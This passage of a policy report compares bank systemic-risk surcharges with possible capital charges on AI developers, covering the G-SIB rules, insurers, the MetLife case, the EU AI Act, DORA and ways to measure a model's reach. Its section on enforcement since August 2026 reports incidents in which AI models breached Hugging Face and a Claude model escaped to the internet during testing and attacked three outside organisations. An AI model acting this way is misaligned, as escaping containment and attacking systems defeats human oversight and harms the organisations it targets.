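Averaging would remove most of the gain from the December maneuver. If the bank in the example cut its foreign claims by $22 billion for all of December, its average for the year would fall by less than $2 billion, or about 0.17 points. Crossing a line would also matter less with narrower steps. The surcharge would still rise by half a percentage point for every 100 points, but each step would be worth $1.5 billion to this bank instead of $7.5 billion.

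The cut in the coefficients is the change that lowers requirements, and most of the argument has been about it. The coefficients would be divided by 1.2 because method 2 scores have grown about 20 percentage points more than method 1 scores since 2020, as bank balance sheets grew during the pandemic. A bank that gets 450 points from the nine indicators with coefficients would get 375 after the cut. Losing 75 points would lower its surcharge by three or four of the new steps, which is $4.5 billion to $6 billion of required capital for a bank with $1.5 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

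Jones Day reports that the average surcharge for the eight American G-SIBs would fall from 2.7 to 2.3 percent, reducing the capital they need to meet it by $23 billion, or 10 percent. The Basel method, which currently sets the surcharge for none of them, would set it for two.

The eight banks want a deeper cut. They are the only members of the Financial Services Forum, according to a joint letter from the Forum and the Bank Policy Institute to the Federal Reserve. The Forum's economists, Campbell and colleagues, argue that a one-time adjustment of 20 percent is far too small because the American economy has grown 91 percent in current dollars since the end of 2012. Adjusting for all of that growth would lower the average surcharge to 1.7 percent, still above the 1.4 percent under the Basel method.

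Their point about drift is fair, but such a large adjustment is hard to reconcile with their own figures. They consider a bank's share of the world market a sensible measure of its importance, yet they found that the size score of a bank with a constant share drifted up by only 29 percent. Adjusting that score for the full 91 percent growth in American output would more than correct the drift. It would leave the score about a third below where it started, even though the bank's market share had not changed, because American output has grown much faster than the dollar value of the world's large banks.

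In Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* (2026), the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, with Jeremy Kress of the University of Michigan, argue against the cut. They accept the averages and the narrower steps. But they say the American measure's divergence from the international one is no reason to lower it, because the two were designed to measure risk differently. They also object to giving short-term funding less weight while the danger from it is growing. Banks' reliance on it has risen from about 30 to 40 percent of risk-weighted assets since 2016.

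The first objection is weaker than the second. The proposal would still leave the American surcharge well above the Basel one, and would remove only the part of the gap that opened after 2019. Whether that part reflected more danger depends on whether a bank that grows along with all the others during a pandemic has become more dangerous, which neither method can show.

Cecchetti, Schoenholtz and Kress put the reduction from the surcharge changes at $33 billion rather than $23 billion. The figures may differ partly because they count different things. Jones Day also describes the reduction as 3.8 percent of the G-SIBs' common equity requirements. Its other figures imply that the largest banks' requirements total roughly $880 billion, and 3.8 percent of that is $33 billion.

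The critics expect the money to go to shareholders rather than into loans, noting that the largest American banks bought back a record $33 billion of shares in the first quarter of 2026. At least one enthusiast agrees. Gayed (2026), in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investment newsletter, recommends shares in JPMorgan Chase partly because the bank could turn the relief into higher payouts. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group for stricter financial rules, wants the requirements raised instead.

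The banks also disagree with one another over the new way of measuring short-term funding. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America objected to it, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it (Volkova, 2026, *Clash of titans*). Under the present formula, a bank with $300 billion of weighted short-term funding gets 70 points if its risk-weighted assets are $1.5 trillion and 210 points if they are $500 billion. The new measure would use the dollar amount alone, so both banks would get the same score, which helps the smaller bank and hurts the larger one. A regulator who writes a formula for AI developers should expect similar disputes over what each measure is divided by.

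The Federal Reserve's board approved the package of proposals in March by six votes to one. Governor Michael Barr dissented, calling the reduction in capital "unnecessary and unwise". The comment period closed on June 18. On December 1, Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the surcharge framework to be final shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The board has scheduled its vote on the final rules for December 10, 2026, according to Gayed. The 2015 rule applies until a new one takes effect. The gap between the American and Basel surcharges is now the widest on record, according to Walker's *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (2026). Six American banks face a higher surcharge under the American rule than they would under the Basel method.

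### Nine insurers on a list

Banks still argue about how large their surcharge should be. Regulators planned one for insurers too, but dropped it before any insurer had to meet it.

Regulators included insurers because of AIG, the insurance group that the US government rescued in 2008. In July 2013, the Financial Stability Board published a list of nine global systemically important insurers. The nine were AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial from the United States, Aviva and Prudential plc from Britain, Allianz from Germany, Axa from France, Generali from Italy and Ping An from China. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, the insurance counterpart of the Basel Committee, wrote the scoring method. The listed insurers were supposed to hold extra capital, called "higher loss absorbency", from 2019.

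The association could not reuse the bank formula unchanged, because an ordinary insurer does not fail the way a bank does. Depositors can withdraw their money on any day, and a rumor may be enough to make them do so. A household with fire insurance gets paid only if its house burns down, so customers cannot all claim at once out of fear. Size may even make an insurer safer, since losses on many unrelated policies tend to even out. AIG's trouble came largely from activities few people would think of as insurance. It sold protection against defaults on mortgage securities, and it lent out securities and invested the cash it received in return.

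The association's 2013 method therefore gave size a weight of only 5 percent, compared with 20 percent for banks. It gave 40 percent to interconnectedness and 45 percent to "non-traditional and non-insurance" activities, so nearly half of an insurer's score depended on separating traditional from non-traditional business, which was hard to do. A life insurance policy is traditional, but many life insurers sell policies that guarantee an investment return and can be cashed in early, which makes them somewhat like bank deposits.

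Insurers also had no common measure on which to base a surcharge. A bank's surcharge is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, which bank supervisors had been calculating by an international method since the late 1980s. Countries valued insurers' promises, some of which run for decades, differently, so the association had to create a basic capital requirement in 2014 before it could design the extra layer in 2015. An AI developer has no equivalent of risk-weighted assets either, and agreeing on a base for the charge might take longer than agreeing on the score.

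In 2017 the Financial Stability Board did not publish a new list of systemically important insurers. Two years later insurance supervisors adopted a different approach, the Holistic Framework, and the Board suspended the list from the start of 2020. It ended the list in December 2022, and the extra capital requirement for insurers never took effect.

Under the new approach, supervisors collect data every year from the largest insurers and from the sector as a whole. They look for dangers building up across many firms, such as a common bet on the same risky assets or a shared exposure to sudden demands for cash, and can use their ordinary powers to respond. The approach covers the whole sector because fifty medium-sized insurers making the same mistake could do as much damage as one giant, and none of the fifty would be on a list of systemically important firms. Scoring AI developers one by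 one would likewise miss a weakness that several developers' models share. But while a surcharge applies automatically once a score crosses a threshold, this approach works only if a supervisor notices the danger and is willing to act on it.

### What the court demanded in the MetLife case

The United States had its own way of singling out insurers. Since 2010, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators led by the Treasury secretary, has been able to place nonbank financial companies under the Federal Reserve's supervision, which can include capital requirements. The council designated MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, struck down the designation.

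In its 2012 guidance, the council committed to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it assumed distress and considered only the consequences. The judge ruled, in part, that the council had changed its policy without admitting or explaining the change.

She also found the council's analysis of the damage inadequate. Under its guidance, a threat to financial stability had to be severe enough to do significant harm to the wider economy. The council had added up how much other firms had at stake in MetLife, but it had not estimated how much they would lose or shown how those losses would disrupt markets.

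Last, Collyer faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The council had argued that Congress had not told it to do so. Collyer relied on a Supreme Court decision from the year before, *Michigan v. EPA*, which held that an agency could not reasonably ignore the cost of its regulation when the law allowed it to act only where "appropriate". MetLife had argued that the costs of designation might themselves weaken the company.

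The score for banks would fail the first of these tests because it deliberately leaves out the likelihood of failure. The Federal Reserve never had to meet that test. Congress had ordered stricter capital standards for large banks in general, so the Federal Reserve could write one formula for all of them, whereas the council had to justify its choice of a single company. The council also lost on likelihood because it had broken its own guidance, which it was free to change and did change in 2023. The ruling on cost was harder to escape because it rested on the law itself. The council dropped its appeal in 2018, so no higher court reviewed either ruling.

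The council has since moved back towards the judge's position. On March 25, 2026, it voted to propose new guidance, which Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Make It Harder to Label Non-Banks 'Too-Big-To-Fail'* (2026) describes as scaling back the framework adopted under President Biden. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the council would look first at risky activities across a market and designate a company only if that approach could not deal with the problem. It would have to assess how likely the company was to get into distress, and designate it only if the benefits justified the costs. The threat would have to be able to cause "severe damage" to the broader economy, whereas the earlier standard was whether it could substantially impair the financial system. A company would also get a chance to fix the problem before the council acted.

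Jonathan Gould, who worked on MetLife's challenge as a private lawyer, now sits on the council as the regulator of national banks and supports the change. Travis Hill, the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, also supports it and doubts that rules designed for large banks can work for many other kinds of business. No company has received the designation in more than a decade.

Even the looser version of this power would not cover an AI developer, because the law applies only to predominantly financial companies, those with at least 85 percent of their revenue or assets from finance. Congress would have to pass a new law, and it could spare the regulator most of the MetLife arguments by setting the threshold itself, as it did for banks. If it left the choice to a council, the council would have to estimate the losses each developer's failure would cause others and be ready to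 defend that estimate in court.

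## How the EU AI Act singles out models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, already sets a legal threshold of this kind for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The threshold applies to models rather than companies. Developers of models "with systemic risk" have extra duties but do not have to hold more money.

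Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on its model and their customers.

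### How a model gets into the category

Under Article 51, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's website, a model has systemic risk if technical tests such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

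In practice, the Act sorts models mostly by how much computation went into training them. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. At a million billion operations per second, one chip would need more than 300 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 chips would need about 12 days. Under Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, computation is one of the relevant approximations for a model's capabilities. The total includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. A developer can estimate it before the model exists, but can run benchmarks only afterward.

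Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will. A company that learns on March 1 that a training run will pass 10^25 operations in June therefore has until March 15.

When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as having systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will judge such arguments. They must be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. A developer could presumably argue that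 its model is weak for the amount of computation used to train it because the training method was inefficient, but not that the model has few users.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The loss of most of the developer's customers might be one such reason. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait at least another six months before asking again.

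The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names no models with systemic risk, though it announces a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content.

### The seven criteria for designation

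When the Commission designates a model, it has to take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- (a) the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) the computation used for training, or a substitute such as its cost, duration or energy use
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
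- (e) tests of the model's capabilities, including how well it learns new tasks, its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market
- (g) the number of registered end-users

Criteria (a) to (e) in the annex describe the model itself, and only (f) and (g) measure how widely a developer has deployed it. The annex does not assign weights to the criteria, whereas each indicator in the bank score has a fixed weight.

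Under criterion (f), the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption has a much weaker effect than the one about training. A model that passes 10^25 training operations is in the category unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. Reaching 10,000 business users meets only one of seven criteria, and the Commission still has to weigh the rest and decide whether the model belongs in the category.

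Ten thousand businesses is a low threshold in an economy with tens of millions of them. The wording lowers it further by including businesses that could use the model but don't. On a literal reading, a cloud company with 10,000 European business customers would meet the threshold on the day it added a small model to its catalogue, even if only 40 of those customers ever tried it.

Criterion (g) sets no threshold, region or period for counting registered users, so someone who registered two years ago and never came back counts as much as someone who uses the model every day. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, is more exact. Its strictest duties begin at an average of 45 million monthly active users in the EU, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Counting registrations also leaves out people who use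 a model through another company's product.

Criterion (e) partly covers what a developer's agents may do, which is another part of its deployment footprint. According to the Commission's FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for a designation. The annex has no criterion for how hard a model is to replace, so a hospital that would need a year to switch models counts as one business user, the same as a hospital that could switch in an afternoon.

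### Whether reach is enough

It is unclear whether the Commission could designate a model of ordinary ability solely because many people use it. Recital 111 supports this idea by describing a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Under Recital 110, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and the words "or an impact" would add little if high capability were always necessary. The Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models describe designation as a way to capture models whose impact matches that of the most advanced ones, and list the number of users among the criteria.

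The main obstacle to classifying a model as a systemic risk on reach alone is the definition in Article 3(65). It requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and mentions reach only as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the market. Even Recital 111 starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". In EU law, recitals help to interpret the articles but cannot override them.

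Hacker and colleagues conclude from the definition that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, since the model must also pose a risk of the kind defined. Which risks qualify depends largely on the word "specific". If it meant that a type of risk must exist only in the most advanced models, it would exclude almost every risk, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it meant only that the risk comes from something advanced models can do, such as writing text, nearly any risk from a cheap model would qualify too. They adopt a middle reading, in which the risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. This fits the Act's general definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the idea in Recital 110 that risk rises by degrees.

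On this reading, the risk from the 1,000 agents that all paid the wrong accounts on the same morning could be systemic if the flaw arose from a degree of autonomy that only the newest models have. The risk would not be systemic if a three-year-old model had the same flaw and failed just as often, even if that model paid the suppliers of half the small businesses in Europe.

Hacker and colleagues think the Act is mistaken here. They point to image models well behind the state of the art that people have used to make fake nude pictures, and to old AI systems in banks that keep failing because of accumulated technical shortcuts. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model can lose its systemic-risk status because rivals have released better ones, even though its users and faults haven't changed. They would not necessarily give up thresholds, which spare small companies and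 give regulators a clear line. But they want the law to present a threshold as a choice about whom to regulate, not as a test of which risks are systemic.

Their reading of the present law is probably right, and a developer that challenged a designation based on reach alone would have a good case. Reach may still matter for models slightly behind the most advanced ones, where the capabilities are debatable and a large number of users could decide the matter. The definition would be a poor starting point for a surcharge, because the damage from copies failing together depends on how many copies there are and what they control. An older, cheaper model may well have more copies in use than the newest one.

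### Duties, and fines for neglecting them

Every developer of a model classified as having systemic risk has the same duties. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate. It must also provide cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

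Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The current code, from July 2025, names four systemic risks, which Hacker and colleagues list as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An ordinary malfunction that hits thousands of customers at once is not one of the four, though the code also requires developers to look for other risks.

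None of these duties involves a bond, capital or insurance. No formula increases them with deployment, so a developer with 12,000 business customers has the same list of duties as one with two million.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. The Commission must first find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, or that it withheld information, ignored a required measure or refused access to its model. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The developer can respond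 before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The 3 percent ceiling on fines is the closest the Act comes to a sum that grows with the size of the developer. Unlike with a bond, the Commission can collect only after a breach, and the developer must be able to pay at that point. A developer whose model caused a disaster would owe no fine if it had followed every rule. Article 101 also gives victims no share of the fines.

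The ceiling on fines depends on the developer's sales rather than the harm it causes. Suppose that a developer with a turnover of €20 billion neglects a known flaw that costs other people €5 billion. The largest possible fine is €600 million, or 12 percent of the damage. This is Shavell's problem again, except that the law, rather than the developer's assets, limits what it can lose. The threat of a fine may still persuade a developer to take cheap precautions, and victims may be able to sue separately. Sales are also a poor measure of how much others depend on a model. A company that earns most of its money from advertising could face a far higher ceiling than a company that sells only AI, even if many more businesses relied on the second company's model.

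### Compared with the list of banks

The words "systemic risk" suggest a closer kinship with bank regulation than the Act's rules have.

| | List of systemically important banks | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What regulators classify | A banking group | A single model |
| What they judge | The harm its failure would do | Its capabilities, or an equivalent impact |
| How they judge it | A score from 13 weighted indicators | A presumption above 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision using seven unweighted criteria |
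| Degrees | Buckets with rising surcharges | In or out |
| Updating | New scores every year | When a developer notifies the Commission, when the Commission designates a model, or on a request for reassessment |
| Main consequence | More capital | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security |

Classifying models one at a time can hide a developer's importance. Suppose a developer sells five models, each to 8,000 different businesses in the EU. None of the five meets the presumption about reach, although 40,000 businesses depend on the company. If the five share training data and methods, they may share faults too. The bank score avoids this problem because it adds up the activities of the whole group.

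Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act's yes-or-no test for systemic risk abandons proportionality, the central principle of risk-based regulation. The test also removes the incentive against further growth that bank supervisors tried to preserve by keeping their top bucket empty, because a developer already in the category takes on no further duty when its number of users doubles.

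The Act uses both relative and fixed measures, as bank surcharge rules do. The test for high-impact capabilities is relative because a model has to match the most advanced ones, much as a bank's score under the Basel method depends on its share of the total. The 10^25 threshold is fixed, like the coefficients in the second American method, and its effect also changes over time. As developers spend more on training, models pass the threshold while falling further behind the best. The Commission can raise the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law, and Recital 111 calls for adjustments over time, though the Federal Reserve took more than ten years to propose changes after making a similar promise.

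The two systems also define systemic risk differently. Carey notes that in finance the term refers to failures that spread through the connections between institutions, while under the Act it also covers a model's effects on society, such as damage to democratic processes. The broader definition is reasonable, but these effects are much harder to measure than one bank's debts to another, which supervisors can count. The EU's category could help a regulator decide which developers should pay a surcharge, but not how much they should pay.

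### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act delayed the power to fine them until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027, so the duties do not yet cover some of the older models that businesses have had the longest to build on.

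To prepare for enforcement, the Commission adopted a procedural regulation, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, on July 20, 2026. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the weights and source code, up to the level the developer's own employees have. It can require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months.

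The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, without first opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach. Formal proceedings can lead to a fine. During them, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. It can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

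The Commission's powers to compel access and to fine developers that refuse may matter more for a future surcharge than the systemic-risk classification does. Shavell's case for compulsory insurance depends on what the insurer can observe, and an insurer sees only what a developer agrees to show it. A regulator that can compel access would be better able than an insurer to lower the bond for a developer that had taken good precautions.

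The first enforcement test concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news on October 14 that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Dublin on October 14, without naming the companies, that the first requests covered security, external evaluation and how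 developers monitor the use of their models.

On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open before the end of the month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

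Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers them at all. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument, because the risks a developer must assess include those that stem from a model's development. The argument looks stronger for a model that was already on sale when its developer tested it than for one that nobody outside the company could use.

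Reach is irrelevant to both incidents, since a model in a test environment may have no customers. A surcharge based only on user numbers would not have covered either incident, but one based on all of a developer's operations, including agents running inside its own laboratory, might have. Even if the Commission imposes fines, Hugging Face and the three other organisations will still have to recover their losses themselves.

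## Measuring how widely a model is used

The AI Act requires the Commission to consider a model's reach but does not explain how to count it. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a method in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published the study, but the conclusions are those of outside experts and not the Commission's position.

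One definition of reach is the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot, but not someone who reads an article the model wrote or whose email it filters. If indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would be included in the reach of every major model, and the figure would be of little use for comparing them.

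The definition suits the harm it is meant to address, which is bias. A chatbot that argued against AI regulation whenever the subject came up might sway each user only a little, but with millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the model were not advanced.

### How the count would work

People use a model either through a user interface, such as a website or phone app, or through an API (application programming interface), a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. The company that runs either one is the model's host. It may be the developer, a cloud company selling access to other firms' models, or an employer running a model for its staff. Under the proposal, each host would report three numbers a month for each model:

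- registered users who sent more than *N* requests through a user interface
- internet addresses that sent more than *N* requests, where the interface needs no registration
- API users who made more than *N* requests

*N* should be higher than one, to leave out people who tried the model once, but low enough to include casual users. For APIs, the proposal counts users rather than requests or access keys, because one user may send millions of requests or hold many keys, and a key is not tied to a particular model.

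The authority would then add up the reports for each model. Suppose a developer's own app has 6 million users in the EU, and a cloud company offers the same model to 40,000 API users. One of those API users is a travel company with a trip-planning assistant that 3 million people use. The cloud company counts the travel company as one user, but the travel company is also a host and reports its own 3 million, which brings the total to 9.04 million.

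Small hosts would not have to report. Röttger and colleagues expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would leave hundreds of hosts reporting. They expect a much higher threshold, probably in the millions, for classifying a model as a systemic risk because of its reach. Nobody has the data to set either threshold well, so they suggest that reporting begin several months before the authority fixes them.

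Röttger and colleagues considered two approaches that would not need the hosts' cooperation. Public data, such as downloads, online mentions and search volume, show how popular a model is, but not how many people in the EU used it last month, and some of these figures are easy to inflate. Surveys fail because the Act classifies individual models, not the apps built on them, and few people know which version of a model they are using. The authority would also have to repeat a large survey about once a month. Only the hosts have the right figures, so the proposal depends on making them report. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows that.

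### What the count misses

Someone who uses the same model at home and through an employer's assistant counts twice, and the travel company counts as one user in addition to its customers. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. That is clearly true of the travel company, but less clearly true of people. If a third of those who use the trip planner also use the developer's app, the total is 1 million too high, or about 12 percent. An error of that size would seldom matter for a single threshold in the millions, but it would matter more often for a surcharge that rises in steps.

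The count leaves out other users. If the travel company were too small to report, its customers would not be counted. If it used the model to sort complaints, with no interface for customers, it would count as one user however many complaints the model handled. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that API figures can be far too low, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

They also leave out models in critical settings, such as hospitals, infrastructure and financial systems, where a model with few users could matter a great deal. In their view "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", although the milder harms of wide use are almost certainly happening already. That is reasonable for a biased chatbot but less reassuring for agents, because their mistakes take effect without anyone having to be persuaded.

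### Counting agents instead of people

The number of people using a model is a poor measure of what its agents could do. The 1,000 agents that pay suppliers would count as 1,000 users if each business had its own API account, but as one user if a single bookkeeping company ran them all. Neither count would include the suppliers who go unpaid.

A surcharge would have to be based on other measures, starting with the number of running agents. This number changes from minute to minute, because one agent may start ten others for a short task and then shut them down. As with banks, an average over the year would be better than a figure for December 31. A developer can see the requests that reach its model but may not be able to tell which come from agents. Computing power is a rougher substitute, which one proposal uses to estimate a model's "blast radius".

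The money agents can spend and the actions they are permitted to take are more direct measures of the harm they could do. If each of the 1,000 agents can pay out $5,000 a day without a person's approval, together they could misdirect $5 million in a day. With a $50 daily limit for office supplies, they could misdirect at most $50,000. Permissions to delete records or change a machine's settings are harder to add up because they have no common unit, so a regulator would probably have to sort them into levels. The developer often doesn't know what its customers allow their agents to do, so the customers would have to report it.

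The surcharge should also reflect how many hospitals, banks and utilities use the model for essential work, and how easily they could replace it. Financial regulators in the EU already collect this kind of information.

### The EU's list of critical technology suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, covers the technology that EU financial firms buy from outside companies. Each firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, and the EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets the numerical tests, and a supplier has to pass all of them before the authorities look at it more closely:

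- It supports critical or important functions at 10 percent or more of the firms in some category, such as insurers, and those firms hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets.
- Systemically important institutions rely on it. For banks, one on the global list is enough, or three of national importance, and there is a similar test for other kinds of firm.
- In some category, at least 10 percent of firms have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move to one.

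A model that handled claims at 12 percent of insurers, holding 30 percent of all insurers' assets, would meet the first test. A model that handled claims at 40 percent of insurers would not meet it if those firms held only 8 percent of the assets. The number of people who type questions into the model makes no difference. In the closer review, the authorities consider how badly an interruption would hurt these firms and how much the firms depend on one another.

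DORA also avoids some of the problems with counting reach. Under its provision on critical suppliers (*Article 31*, online copy by Advisera), the authorities consider indirect reliance through subcontractors, so they would still take into account a developer whose model reaches banks through a cloud company. They also assess a corporate group as a whole, whereas the AI Act classifies models one at a time.

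The European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA on November 18, 2025. It has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Regulators directly oversee how the listed companies manage risk, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains, but the companies do not have to hold extra capital. Unlisted companies can apply to join the list, which few would do if listing cost them billions.

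DORA would be a better model for a surcharge than the reach count, but it would be harder to copy. Financial firms are used to reporting to supervisors, whereas a regulator of AI developers would need similar registers from hospitals, power companies and perhaps ordinary businesses. The test of replaceability also depends on judgments about switching providers, which most firms have never tried.

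### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, the users of one widely available model had to replace it overnight. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to either (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

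Anthropic's other models stayed available. In its own apps, new sessions ran on another model, usually Opus 4.8 or the user's chosen default. Software that called Fable 5 through the API received an error until someone updated the software, according to a notice from Anthropic that 9to5Mac reproduced.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied the pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) of 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. In those three days, 82.3 percent of their pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark.

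Changes in access to Fable 5 barely affected the programmers' output. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day each before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended. The share of pull requests added to a project's code within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3 points). After the model came back, only 26.9 percent of their pull requests mentioned it.

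This suggests that Fable 5 was easy to replace, at least for programmers, but the measure is weak. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that 95 percent had been merged by the people who opened them, usually within half an hour, so worse code might have gone through just as quickly. The model had also been out for only three days. Forrester's *Total Recall*, a commentary by a research firm that advises businesses, notes that most large companies had not yet built anything substantial on it. A model that thousands of firms had spent a year building into their products would be harder to replace.

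The episode also shows that a model can be available to many people while few depend on it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A measure that counted everyone who could have used it would have ranked it among the most important models in the world in the week when hardly anyone depended on it.

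For a surcharge on developers, the bigger limitation is that most of these programmers moved to another Anthropic model. If all of Anthropic's models had become unavailable, they would have needed a rival's tools and accounts on the same day as Anthropic's other customers, and the rival might not have had enough computing power for them all. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the two models without warning or any contractual remedy. Forrester adds that a firm may unknowingly depend on a model that a supplier has built into another product. A regulator would probably learn more by asking large customers to work without a developer's models for a day than by asking whether they thought they could.

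### A score of 3,600 points

The measures in this table could go into a score like the one for banks. Each category counts for a fifth of the score, as in the Basel method. All the figures are invented.

| Category | One developer | All developers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using its models each month | 400 million | 1 billion | 40% |
| Running agents, averaged over the year | 7 million | 20 million | 35% |
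| Money its agents can move in a day without approval | $5 billion | $10 billion | 50% |
| Hospitals, banks and utilities using its models for essential work | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30% |
| Business customers that would need more than a month to replace it | 50,000 | 200,000 | 25% |

The average share is 36 percent, which gives a score of 3,600 points. If the regulator gave half the weight to the money that agents control and split the rest equally, the score would rise to 4,125.

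JPMorgan Chase, the highest-scoring bank in the world, is in the bucket for 430 to 529 points. The Committee's rules extend the Basel scale by one percentage point for every 100 points, which would put the developer in bucket 35, with a surcharge of 33.5 percent. The Federal Reserve's formula gives 2.18 × ln(3,600 ÷ 130), or about 7.2 percent. The two methods differed by only a tenth of a percentage point for the bank with 340 points, but neither was meant for scores as high as the developer's.

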